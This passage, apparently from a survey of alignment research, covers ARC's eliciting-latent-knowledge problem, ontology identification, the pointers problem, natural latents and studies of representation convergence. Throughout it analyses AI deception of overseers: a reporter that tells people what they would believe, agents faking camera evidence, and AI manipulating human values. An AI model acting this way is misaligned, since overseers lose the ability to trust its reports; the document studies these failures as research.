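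Lu and colleagues then worked out some of what the state contained. In its early stages, each network represents the electric charge of the amino acids. When the researchers altered the state so that it represented two facing stretches of a protein as having opposite charges, the network predicted hairpins, much as a chemist would expect, because opposite charges attract. In the later stages, a linear formula applied to the state recovered the distances between parts of the chain, accounting for about 90% of the variation. They describe the mechanisms as "recognizable to a structural biologist".

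This partly answers ARC's example. Biologists already had the concepts that the researchers found, and the three networks had learned them separately. But the study covers short stretches of 12 to 25 amino acids, and the researchers note that contacts between distant parts of a protein might need different mechanisms. They also started with trained networks, so they showed that people can sometimes understand what gradient descent has found, which is closer to reading the aliens' code than to discovering it by science.

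Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, covered much more of one of these networks by automating the explanations. They trained additional networks to break its internal states into simpler features, and a language model then labelled 8,567 of them. They checked the links where one feature strongly influenced another, and known biochemistry supported about 73% of them. The unsupported links included one from a feature for contacts within a helix to a feature for valine, an amino acid that tends to disfavour helices.

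An unsupported link could come from a wrong label, a quirk of the network or undiscovered biology, and the 73% figure doesn't distinguish between them. An AI that exploited undiscovered biology would be using links of the last kind. Automated labelling suggests that explaining a network need not take large teams of scientists, though neither study was designed to compare the resources needed for a full explanation with those needed for training.

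Chess offers a more direct test of whether people can learn something new from a network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied AlphaZero, a program that became far stronger than any person by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its internal state that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept the directions that seemed to be absent from human games and that helped another AI improve. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these directions, and afterwards the grandmasters were better at finding AlphaZero's moves.

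So people can learn some of what a superhuman system knows, even when it is hard to put into words. One of the concepts roughly involved manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and the researchers thought any label would oversimplify it. But they had deliberately selected teachable concepts, and their students were among the best players in the world. The study therefore can't rule out ARC's counterexample, which needs only one useful fact that no feasible teaching could convey.

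Studies of debate mostly test the assumption that ARC granted to the builder. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries from 41.3% to 57.61%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate improved judgements of claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while advice from a single AI gave mixed results. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the forms of assistance it tested had no overall advantage over simply letting people consult the model.

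These gains are useful, but judges who are wrong two times in five can't supply the almost error-free labels that ARC needed. Labelling only the cases they were sure of would leave out many of the hard ones that the scheme was meant to add. The problem may also get worse as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the system being overseen grew stronger.

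*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, from 2022, found that simple formulas could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal state, although the system had never seen a human game and its training did not reward playing like a person. This makes it less likely that the best model of a subject would leave out all familiar concepts, at least in chess. But AlphaZero receives the position of every piece as its input, so it starts with the objects that chess players talk about. A predictor trained on camera footage has to learn which objects to represent, and those might not include diamonds.

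## Why was the failure described as an ontology mismatch?

Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for a special case of ELK in which the predictor forecasts by inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human's model. The hard part is finding the correspondence.

Calling the failure an ontology mismatch implies three things. First, the predictor's model is good enough to forecast footage accurately, and people's model is good enough to reason about vaults and diamonds. Second, there is a correspondence between the two models, so "the diamond is gone" is true or false in the predictor's terms too. Third, training on people's answers doesn't identify that correspondence, because the human simulator's answers match the honest ones wherever people can check.

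The claim that a correspondence exists has the least support, since ARC had no general account of what the correspondence would be. A later post, *implications of automated ontology identification*, raised the question of where a system's information about human values would come from if it could learn the correspondence from a small set of answers to objective questions. One commenter's first reaction was that the information came from assuming a true boundary.

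### Bug, bad data or dishonesty

The human simulator gets the lowest possible loss when everything works as designed, so checking the code or training for longer, as one would for a training bug, would not help.

Treating the failure as a data problem would mean collecting better labels. This is worth doing, and each of ARC's improved datasets ruled out an earlier bad reporter, but it stops working when the labellers have no concepts for what the predictor knows.

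A researcher who suspected dishonesty would look for signs of lying, such as a reporter that calculates one answer and outputs another. The human simulator may show no such sign, because it outputs exactly what it calculates. The evidence of the theft is in the predictor. To notice that the reporter's answer contradicts this evidence, the researcher would have to know which part of the predictor's state means "theft", which is the original problem.

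Describing the failure as a mismatch points researchers toward comparing the two models, working out what makes one correspondence between them right, and building a preference for it into training. It also suggests building predictors whose concepts are closer to human ones, though this could make their forecasts less accurate.

The failure can occur without a mismatch, since the theorems of Friedl and colleagues assume that both sides use the same variables. But when the variables match, an honest reporter only has to copy values across, and a mild preference for simple reporters might be enough to select it. A mismatch makes honest translation long and complicated, and it can also leave people unable to label the cases that matter. So the description fits the cases where ARC's repairs failed better than it fits human simulation in general.

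### Physics, sociology and mess

In the textbook example of a mismatch, people's model of the world consists of solid objects and fluids, while the AI's consists of atoms. In another version, people use the standard model of particle physics and the AI uses vibrating strings. Christiano and colleagues found such cases useful for building simple examples, but didn't think they were very likely.

An AI might instead use higher-level concepts that people lack. ARC imagined one that makes long-term predictions from alien principles about memes and sociology, without referring to any individual's beliefs or preferences. It should still be good at predicting what individuals say, since its principles have consequences for their behavior. But the model has no variable for what Alice wants, so if someone asks, it may be easier for a reporter to predict her words and infer her wishes from them as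 a person would.

ARC worried most about messy mismatches, where the AI's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and people might not recognise them as concepts at all. An AI might mix rules of thumb about how to think with its beliefs about particular things, or reason directly from a tangle of correlations that has no hierarchy. Christiano and colleagues gave large language models as a real example, because researchers could recognise some structures in them but much remained obscure. They thought these models might mostly use human concepts that nobody had yet found in them, but might also become harder to understand as they improved.

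There is little evidence for this fear. ARC's most detailed example, the Game of Life, is a physics mismatch, the kind it thought unlikely, and it had no comparable example of a messy mismatch. Christiano and colleagues partly explained this by saying that people may lack the language to describe such models. That may be true, but it makes the claim difficult to test, and they conceded that the more optimistic stories were also plausible.

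### The formal problem

ARC's problem statement starts with the unaligned benchmark, which consists of an architecture M with parameters θ, a loss ℒ, and an optimisation algorithm that finds parameters θ* with low loss. The loss could come from forecasting video, predicting people's labels for images, or acting for a reward, so the problem isn't limited to predictors.

A solution consists of a modified architecture M⁺ and a training procedure that finds parameters θ⁺ for it, using a similar amount of computation. M⁺ has the same inputs and outputs as M, but after producing its other outputs it can answer a question Q in ordinary language. The trained model must meet three conditions:

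- It runs in about the same time as the benchmark.
- When nobody asks a question, its loss is about the same: ℒ(M⁺ with θ⁺) ≈ ℒ(M with θ*).
- When somebody asks Q, it doesn't give an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer A′.

The last condition doesn't require true answers, so a model that never detected the theft can answer that the diamond is safe and still meet it. Without the other conditions, a developer could succeed by training a model too weak to know anything. The condition on the loss prevents this, because such a model would forecast badly.

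### What counts as knowing

Christiano and colleagues give seven informal signs that a model knew A′ was better. Suppose the question is whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, A is "yes" and A′ is "no". The signs are then:

1. The question is clearly about something in the world, both in this case and in the relevant training examples.
2. The answers are very different. If they were estimates of a quantity, the gap would have to be large compared with the uncertainty about it.
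3. The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand, such as what the pedestal looks like from the door.
4. The AI understands how people use the words, including in hypothetical cases, and would answer correctly where people could work out the answer.
5. The fact matters to the loss, so the best forecasts would be different if the diamond were somewhere else.
6. Some feature of the AI's computation tracks where the diamond is, and this helps to lower its loss.
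7. In this particular case, the AI's output gets a much lower loss in the real world, where the diamond is gone, than it would if "yes" were the better answer, and it does so because of that same feature.

The seventh sign excludes some thefts that seem obvious. If the fake footage matched, frame for frame, what a working camera would have recorded, the forecast would score the same whether or not the diamond was there. A case is clear only if knowing about the fake improves the predictor's forecast, perhaps by letting it predict that a shadow in a looped recording will never move. But Christiano and colleagues refer only to "some kind of counterfactual", so other comparisons might be allowed.

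They don't claim that these signs are necessary for knowledge, or that anyone can test for them in an arbitrary model. A builder could still argue that a model showing all seven didn't know. They didn't expect a formal definition until somebody solved the problem, and expected to rely on human judgement until then. Human judgement is good enough for rejecting schemes, because the failures found so far are obvious. It would be much less useful for approving a scheme that had no obvious failures.

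### The replaced chair and the miasma

Narrow elicitation has to give sensible results even when the AI's concepts are very different from a person's. Christiano and colleagues test this with an AI that represents the world as constantly changing fields, in which no object stays the same from one moment to the next. Someone asks it whether the chair in front of them is the one they sat on a minute ago.

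If nothing unusual has happened, the AI should say yes. People explain why the chair at 7:06 looks almost identical to the chair at 7:05 by saying that it's the same chair. But if somebody secretly swapped it for a lookalike at 7:05, that explanation would be plainly wrong. The chair would look the same because somebody had chosen a good match. If they had replaced it piece by piece during that minute, people might disagree about whether it was still the same chair, but they would agree that something had happened to it.

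It is therefore useful to ask why something looks the way it does. People have an ordinary explanation for most of what they see, and tampering produces the same appearance for a different reason. A faked video could show almost anything, so if it shows people going about their normal business, someone has deliberately made it do so.

In another example, people think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while their AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say there was miasma, without having to explain germs, because something real causes the pattern that people use the word for. If a bioterrorist got hold of the guest list and poisoned all ten, it should say there wasn't, even though people would see the same pattern. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't accept a wrong answer about miasma as a counterexample, though, because the concept is too poor for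 unambiguous statements.

Narrow elicitation lets the AI leave out much of what it knows. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say "7" when Alice asks for a random number. People have no explanation for his choice beyond chance, so the AI may answer "chance". But if the machines have replaced the part of his brain that remembers capitals, and make him say "Paris" when she asks for the capital of France, the AI isn't allowed to say that he learned it at school. ARC hoped to deal separately with manipulation through events that people regard as random, by comparing many possible futures that looked equally good to people.

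### Ontological crises

Researchers had been working on an older version of this problem for a decade. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) described an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its goal refers to things that may no longer appear in its model, and it can't plan until it reinterprets the goal. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

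He worked with small models that have a finite number of hidden states. Let O₀ be the old model, O₁ the new one, and U the agent's utility function, which scores how good each state of O₀ is. If φ translates each state of O₁ into a probability distribution over states of O₀, the agent can score new states with U ∘ φ, which applies φ first and then U.

To choose φ, de Blanc also defined a translation φ⁻¹ in the other direction and required each model to be able to stand in for the other. Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ describe how action x changes the state in each model, and A₀ and A₁ what the agent observes in each state. Then a good translation should give

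T₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ  and  A₁ ≈ A₀ φ,

and the same with the models exchanged. The first formula says that translating into the old model, acting there and translating back should give the result that the new model predicts.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs of a simple search matched the two ends with the old ends and the squares beside them with the old inner squares. It split the middle square about equally between the old inner squares. The agent still wanted to stand at the right end, as one would hope.

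De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it wouldn't be practical for large models. Christiano and colleagues found that it also selects the human simulator. Suppose that in state X someone has tampered with the sensors so that the scene looks to people like state Y. Translating X as Y matches both the observations and what people expect to happen next, so the method chooses that translation over "the sensors have been made to show Y". The corridor didn't reveal this problem because nothing in it could deceive the agent.

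### The diamond maximiser

De Blanc worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nate Soares took up the question there in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015). He started from AIXI, an idealised agent defined by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

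AIXI avoids ontological crises because its reward is part of what it observes, and its observations keep the same format whatever it learns about physics. Soares argued that this doesn't help people who care about the world, because an agent rewarded for smiling faces on a video feed will probably put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera. His example, given six years before SmartVault, shows the same failure.

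He concluded that a goal must refer to what actually happens, and he set aside the complications of human values by choosing a very simple goal. The agent's score would be the amount of diamond, defined as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. But the agent's model of the world is a computer program that predicts observations, so computing the score requires finding what in the program corresponds to atoms. Soares called this problem ontology identification. He thought an accurate model would probably contain something roughly like atoms, even if it ran on quantum mechanics, but that the match might be convoluted and full of edge cases.

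Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, posed the same challenge as the open problem of how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given an enormous computer. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes two difficulties. People may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or they may know but be unable to find diamonds in the agent's model. ARC's problem is mostly the second difficulty.

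The page uses an agent called AIXI-atomic to show what can go wrong. Its programmers know only classical physics, so they let it consider only universes made of classical atoms, where diamonds are easy to count. When it sees evidence of nuclear and quantum physics, it can't conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest explanation still available is that a gigantic computer, built of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer, and nobody can predict what it would do in ours.

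A sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody had even a candidate formula for it, although de Blanc had proposed one for small models. The step can also involve a judgement about values. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon.

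Arbital's page suggests restricting the agent to models that people know how to search. In a Bayes net, for example, a goal could refer to the cause of a picture of a diamond. But the net might only simulate another program that does the real modelling, and the diamond would be as hard to find as before.

A commenter on the page suspected that the problem came from the diamond example, which encourages people to write a model of the world by hand. Another commenter proposed letting the system learn from its observations how words correspond to the world, so that its idea of a "programmer" would adjust as its model of physics changed. This is close to ARC's baseline scheme and avoids the crisis over atoms, but a system that learns words from how people use them may learn what people would say rather than what is true.

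### What ARC changed

Christiano and colleagues wrote that anyone who thinks ELK is important should give "significant epistemic credit" to the MIRI researchers who had worked on the problem long before. They also considered John Wentworth's pointers problem essentially the same as ELK, and Yudkowsky's strawberry example a version of their counterexample.

Earlier work aimed for a translation reliable enough to judge strange new situations, whereas ARC wanted only plain answers about things like tampering, which excludes the carbon-14 case. Earlier work also concerned an agent whose concepts change as it learns, while ARC asked how to train a reporter for a model that gradient descent produces. ARC considered this second change mostly a difference of framing, but it connected the problem to existing machine learning and to methods that change the training loss.

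ARC was also less confident that a predictor would contain anything resembling a model of the world, so it preferred the broader name "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). It considered the title "narrow ontology identification" and discussed it with other researchers, including some at MIRI, but decided that the differences were large enough for a new term. ARC admitted that ELK might be too broad, since solving it probably means overcoming many other difficulties, and that ontology identification might be a more productive focus.

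### Learned optimisers

The main difficulty that ontology identification leaves out is learned optimisation, where the trained model itself runs a search or a learning process. For example, a predictor might identify the kinds of objects in a scene and quickly train a small model of how they interact. The small model would then have its own latent knowledge, represented in concepts that might differ for every input.

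An honest reporter would have to solve a small ELK problem for each input, by training an inner reporter for the inner model. This need not add much computation, because the predictor is already solving a learning problem for each input. But nothing pushes the outer reporter to do this honestly. It could instead use ordinary gradient descent to train an inner reporter that answers as a person would, which Christiano and colleagues call the meta-human-simulator.

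They had three tentative ideas for preventing this:

- Developers could find the inner learner, show it to people and let them apply ELK to it directly, then train the outer reporter on the answers.
- The reporter could have to supply a certificate, meaning evidence that an answer is good. If a solution to ELK worked by choosing the fastest reporter that answers well, for instance, the inner reporter would have to pass a similar test.
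- A solution for the outer model might carry over to inner ones without any change, though they doubted that any rule they had considered would do so.

A predictor might also use an inner model to plan its own thinking, for example by choosing which calculations to do on a scratchpad. Those calculations could develop further latent knowledge, which would create a second ELK problem.

Christiano was originally worried that gradient descent might produce a capable agent with goals of its own, so he looked for ways to learn what such an agent knows without creating it. Ontology identification was the most obvious obstacle, because even with the agent's model, people who couldn't interpret it wouldn't know whether the agent's plans were dangerous.

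ARC put learned optimisation aside because any solution to it would probably build on a solution to ontology identification, the simpler case. But ARC was uneasy about this division, because it saw the two difficulties as genres of counterexample without a precise boundary and distrusted research that assumes one is solved in order to study the other. It was also very uncertain whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of what remained of ELK. If ARC had needed to cope with a powerful AI at short notice, it would have combined many imperfect reporters and training penalties. It thought this might work for ontology identification but would almost certainly fail in large enough models that had learned to optimise.

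## What is the pointers problem, and when do two world models share a concept?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth came to the pointers problem by asking what human values are about. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he imagined an AI that shows a person snapshots of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. One world contains a genocide in a country that the news rarely covers, and another doesn't. The person would much prefer the world without the genocide, but the snapshots look alike, so they rank the two about equally. They rank a third world low because its snapshots show mass graves on the news. The AI may then conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news.

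Suppose the person would score a world 100 if it had no genocide and 0 if it had one. Based on the snapshots, they think each world has a 1% chance of an unseen genocide, so they give both worlds 99. The correct scores are 100 and 0, and an AI that learns from the person's scores can't tell the worlds apart.

### Values that depend on unobserved variables

Wentworth models a person as an agent with a causal model of the world, which is a Bayes net whose arrows run from causes to effects. If X stands for all the variables in the model and A for the agent's action, the agent picks the action with the highest value of

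E[u(X) | do(A)]

Here u is the utility function, do(A) means that the agent carries out A, and E is the average over everything the agent is unsure of, according to its own model. Most of X is latent. People infer trees, cars and other people from light and sound, so their utility depends mostly on variables they never observe. It depends on the actual values of those variables, not on what the person believes them to be. Someone may want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be living happily, and never find out whether that is true. In a later review of his post, Wentworth gave the example of paying to have a name engraved on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. The customer cares whether the name is there but may never know.

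An agent doesn't have to calculate u to make a choice. If u is a sum of many terms and an action affects only one, the agent can compare its options on that term alone. This is how people can value the happiness of strangers they will never think about. But an AI that watches their choices then learns nothing about how much they value those strangers.

An AI that tries to maximise u on the person's behalf has to find out what the person's variables correspond to. Wentworth describes several obstacles:

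- A variable may have no counterpart at all. Someone may care about the happiness of ghosts.
- The person may never have estimated the variable, so they have no opinion for the AI to learn.
- Observations may not determine it. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video.
- The person's whole model may predict badly, in which case its variables may not match anything real.

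Asking people to rank actions instead of worlds doesn't avoid these obstacles, because people would still need an accurate model to predict each action's effects, and the action would have to make sense in that model. A premodern thinker, for example, might have no way to represent genetic engineering.

Wentworth defines the pointers problem as working out which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in an agent's model, and what "correspond" means. If an AI adopts the person's model, it will forecast badly, but if it keeps its own, that model may have no variables to which the person's utility function u applies.

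He thought this was the main conceptual barrier to alignment, but not a hopeless one. "Tree" refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different model could still notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

### Is it enough for the AI to understand?

One commenter expected a very capable AI to understand what people mean by English words, so a sentence would be enough to pick out the right variables. Wentworth replied that the AI must also act on that meaning. Suppose developers train an AI to maximise how often someone presses a button, and the person promises to press it if the AI designs a fusion power generator. The AI may understand the request perfectly and still supply a design whose side effects the person won't notice until after pressing the button.

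The commenter thought this combined two problems. An alien might share our concept of happiness and not care about it, which is different from a child believing in ghosts, a concept with no real counterpart. Wentworth answered that the pointers problem is to specify what people want well enough that a system that faithfully followed specifications could use the specification, and that the existence of a counterpart is only part of this.

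Language models have since strengthened the commenter's case. A later comment pointed out that GPT-4 could handle a request to pass the butter without anyone having defined butter. This is good evidence that a model trained on human writing has some counterpart for "butter". It doesn't show that developers can locate that counterpart, or that the model would report truthfully on butter nobody can see.

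A reviewer found Wentworth's question important but not very new, because de Blanc had already studied an agent whose goal refers to an outdated model. The reviewer's main criticism was that people learn. A person assigns weights, called a prior, to many possible models rather than holding one fixed, mistaken model. The reviewer proposed defining utility in a coarse model that leaves many details open, and allowing only detailed models that come with a map back to the coarse one. The person's utility would then apply to any model they might come to believe. This works only if the coarse model is loose enough to fit the real world.

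Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, also wanted the AI to use the person's prior, specifically the one the person would endorse on reflection. Suppose an AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese. A person who doesn't trust that belief won't trust the AI's plans, even if its utility function is exactly right. If the person does trust the AI's model, an AI that reasons from the person's prior will trust it too, so using that prior loses nothing.

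Demski doubted that researchers could find a general way to match two models, or that they needed one. Wentworth thought a general method probably exists, provided it can report that it found no match instead of returning a wrong one. He agreed that deciding what to do without a match would take more philosophical work.

### Five problems under one name

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021), Demski separated several problems that discussions of Wentworth's post had run together. All of them matter because of Goodhart's law, which in this setting means that optimising an approximation of human values tends to produce bad results where the approximation is wrong. He distinguished:

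- **Amplified values.** People can't fully evaluate their own values, so researchers have to define what a better evaluation would be. Debate and iterated amplification are attempts to do this.
- **Compressed pointers.** Developers can't write human values down in full. They need a short specification that leads a system to learn the rest.
- **Identifiability.** Many combinations of values and irrational habits explain the same behaviour, and a preference for simple explanations doesn't settle which is right.
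- **Ontology mismatch.** Even a complete account of human values would use human concepts, which the AI may not have.
- **Manipulation.** An AI that is unsure what people value may gain by changing their values to ones it can satisfy more easily.

Demski read Wentworth as writing mainly about ontology mismatch, with some attention to amplified values. Demski's own example of a mismatch is depression, which people treat as a single hidden variable that causes a set of symptoms, but which many psychologists think is a set of conditions that reinforce one another. Suppose people could think of it only as one variable, and an AI modelled all the linked conditions but had no variable for depression. The AI could help more effectively than people could, but it would have to avoid both adopting the flawed human model and convincing people that depression has been cured.

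Wentworth's answer was to translate between the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski objected that there might be no good translation, in which case the AI should recognise the failure and not use the least bad translation. He preferred to start from what the person has reason to believe. Let D be how depressed someone really is, according to the person's model, H the person's estimate of D, and R the AI's estimate. The person should be confident that R tracks D, and may even think R tracks it better than H does, as they might with a brilliant psychiatrist's estimate. Training R to agree with H would reward the AI for fooling people.

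The direct translator and the human simulator differ in the same way. Demski's condition states what developers should aim for but gives them nothing to train on, because nobody observes D.

Demski also reworked the ghost example, because readers had objected that if there are no ghosts, nobody needs to make them happy. In his version, a society bases its whole morality on pleasing the ghosts of its ancestors. Someone who learns that there are no ghosts could keep the old rules without the explanation, drop every value that the ghosts justified, or keep only the values they would have reached anyway. A translation can't determine which option they should choose. One commenter found such cases contrived, because most motives for protecting one's family, for example, don't depend on a belief in ghosts.

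### Values to optimise and questions to answer

ARC considered the pointers problem essentially the same as ELK. When it announced its report in December 2021, it linked to Wentworth's post as a similar statement of the core difficulty.

The two problems have the same structure, because in both an AI can fit a person's feedback by copying the person's mistaken estimate of a latent variable. A correct map c from the AI's model to the person's would mostly solve both. The AI could use it to answer questions about a state s′ of its own model, or to score that state as u(c(s′)).

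Wentworth's map has to cover more than ARC's. Wentworth needs inputs for a utility function that an AI will optimise, so the map must cover everything a person cares about, including strangers and perhaps ghosts. ARC wants answers to particular questions and lets people judge those answers by their own values. Because it asks only questions with unambiguous answers, it can leave ghosts out. But the owner of the SmartVault still searches for the plan with the best report, so ARC's map also has to withstand optimisation wherever it applies.

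### When must a counterpart exist?

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent can be sure that its latent variable has a counterpart in another agent's model. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them differently, Alice with a latent variable Λ_A and Bob with Λ_B.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

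- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes close to meeting both conditions. Someone can estimate it very precisely from any one small region. Once they know it, they can learn almost nothing more about a distant region from the motion of the molecules in the first.

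If Bob's variable meets the mediation condition and Alice's is natural, then Alice's must be a function of Bob's. Given Λ_B, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both always equal Λ_A, and independent quantities that are always equal can't vary. So each value of Λ_B allows only one value of Λ_A.

The converse also holds, so a variable that isn't natural has no such guarantee. Bob could choose X₁ as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, and he could choose X₂ for the same reason. For Alice's variable to be a function of whatever Bob picks, it must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

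Real cases rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell extend the result to approximate ones and measure the remaining uncertainty in bits. In their example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same again. One batch nearly determines the other's majority, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The coin's bias meets the mediation condition exactly, so the mediation error is zero. The theorem limits the total error to the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

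In the vault, X₁ could be the view through the door and X₂ the reading of a scale under the pedestal. If each shows whether the diamond is there, and nothing else connects them, then the diamond's presence is a natural latent. If an AI makes the same predictions and its variables fully explain the connection between the view and the scale, those variables must contain enough information to determine whether the diamond is there, however different they are from ours.

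### What the theorem doesn't guarantee

The theorem allows an AI to know far more than people do, because the two agents only have to agree about X₁ and X₂. However, they also have to agree on how to divide the world into those two parts, and often no natural latent exists. For example, the heights of a father and son are related, but neither height alone reveals exactly what they have in common.

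Redundancy fails if a thief fakes both the view and the scale reading, because neither observation then shows whether the diamond is there. The approximate theorem tolerates such failures because it averages over all cases. Suppose tampering happens once in 1,000 cases and the AI's variables then carry no information about whether the diamond is there. A yes-or-no question has at most one bit of uncertainty, so these cases add at most 0.001 bits to the average, far less than the 0.12 in the coin example. The guarantee can therefore hold even if translation fails in every case that matters to ARC.

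The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the counterpart. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. But they offer an intuitive reason to expect different minds to use the same latents. A natural latent contains the least information that fully explains the connection between the observations, so systems with limited capacity that predict one observation from another should tend to represent it.

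### Do different networks agree?

Wentworth and Lorell cite some evidence that this already happens. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) restates two reasons to expect this convergence. Gradient descent tends to find simple structures, and the more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations work for all of them.

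Researchers test the hypothesis by giving pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model. Each model turns each input into a list of numbers, which the researchers treat as a point in space. They then check whether pictures that are close together in the vision model have captions that are close together in the language model.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated this with 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of models. They found that two features of the method inflate the scores of larger models. Larger models use longer lists of numbers, which make unrelated models look similar when there are few examples. They also tend to have more layers, so reporting the best match among all pairs of layers gives them more chances of a high score by luck.

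To correct for this, they shuffled the captions many times and recomputed the best match after each shuffle. They took the score s that only 5% of shuffled results exceeded, and rescaled the real score r to (r − s)/(1 − s), or to zero if r was below s. If the real score is 0.5 and s is 0.4, the corrected score is about 0.17.

One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities at once. Its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. Another measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, which would be about 1% by chance. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that the neighbours of each item increasingly match across models, but found little evidence that the models' overall geometry converges.

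You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this comparison changed two things at once, because the neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. So they built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 items into one network, then counted the links that two models had in common. All 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would explain, and larger models generally shared more.

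They then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well. Each shared link counts for exp(−|difference in log length| / τ), so a smaller τ is stricter. The table shows the fraction of each score that remained and the weight of a link whose length differs by 5% between the two models.

| τ | Weight of a link that differs by 5% | Local score remaining | Global score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
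| 1 | 0.95 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test is bound to lower the scores, as You and colleagues acknowledge, but the advantage of larger models also shrank, which is more informative. Models seem to be converging much more on how things are related than on how far apart they are. That is fairly encouraging for questions such as whether an object is a diamond, which depend more on grouping things correctly than on exact distances.

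But it is weak evidence about hidden facts, because the tests used pictures and captions that people had chosen, and a caption usually describes what anyone can see. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly points out that a representation depends on the data researchers feed in as well as on the model, and adds that researchers don't agree on what representations are converging to. Agreement may also be limited to the early stages of processing. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models had a CKA similarity of 0.875 before they settled on an answer and 0.274 afterwards, though Gröger and colleagues found CKA to be inflated.

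*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar internal structure doesn't settle what a representation refers to. Philosophers call one form of this the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs both when a diamond is on the pedestal and when a convincing fake is there, it could mean "diamond" or "diamond or convincing fake". Two networks could agree perfectly and both have the second concept, so their agreement wouldn't show the vault's owner whether the diamond is real.

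### Do networks and people agree?

Networks trained on human language seem to have both familiar and unfamiliar categories. *Asking without Telling* (2020) examined two early language models, BERT and ELMo, by training a simple classifier on their internal states. The classifier was required to divide the examples into subclasses of its own. Some of the subclasses matched human categories, such as whether a name belonged to a person. Others differed from the standard labels, such as a split between large and small numbers.

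AlphaZero is a stronger test because it learned chess without human games. To estimate how far its internal states went beyond human play, Schut and colleagues fed it positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, then counted the independent directions that each set covered in one of the network's late layers. AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 and the human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. This is only a rough proxy for the number of concepts, but it suggests a large overlap.

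To choose which concepts to teach, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each candidate, and rejected 97.6% of the candidates at this stage. A novelty check removed 27.1% of the rest. These figures don't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people, because a rejected candidate might have been a familiar idea or a pattern that applied to only one position.

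Each of the four grandmasters solved puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

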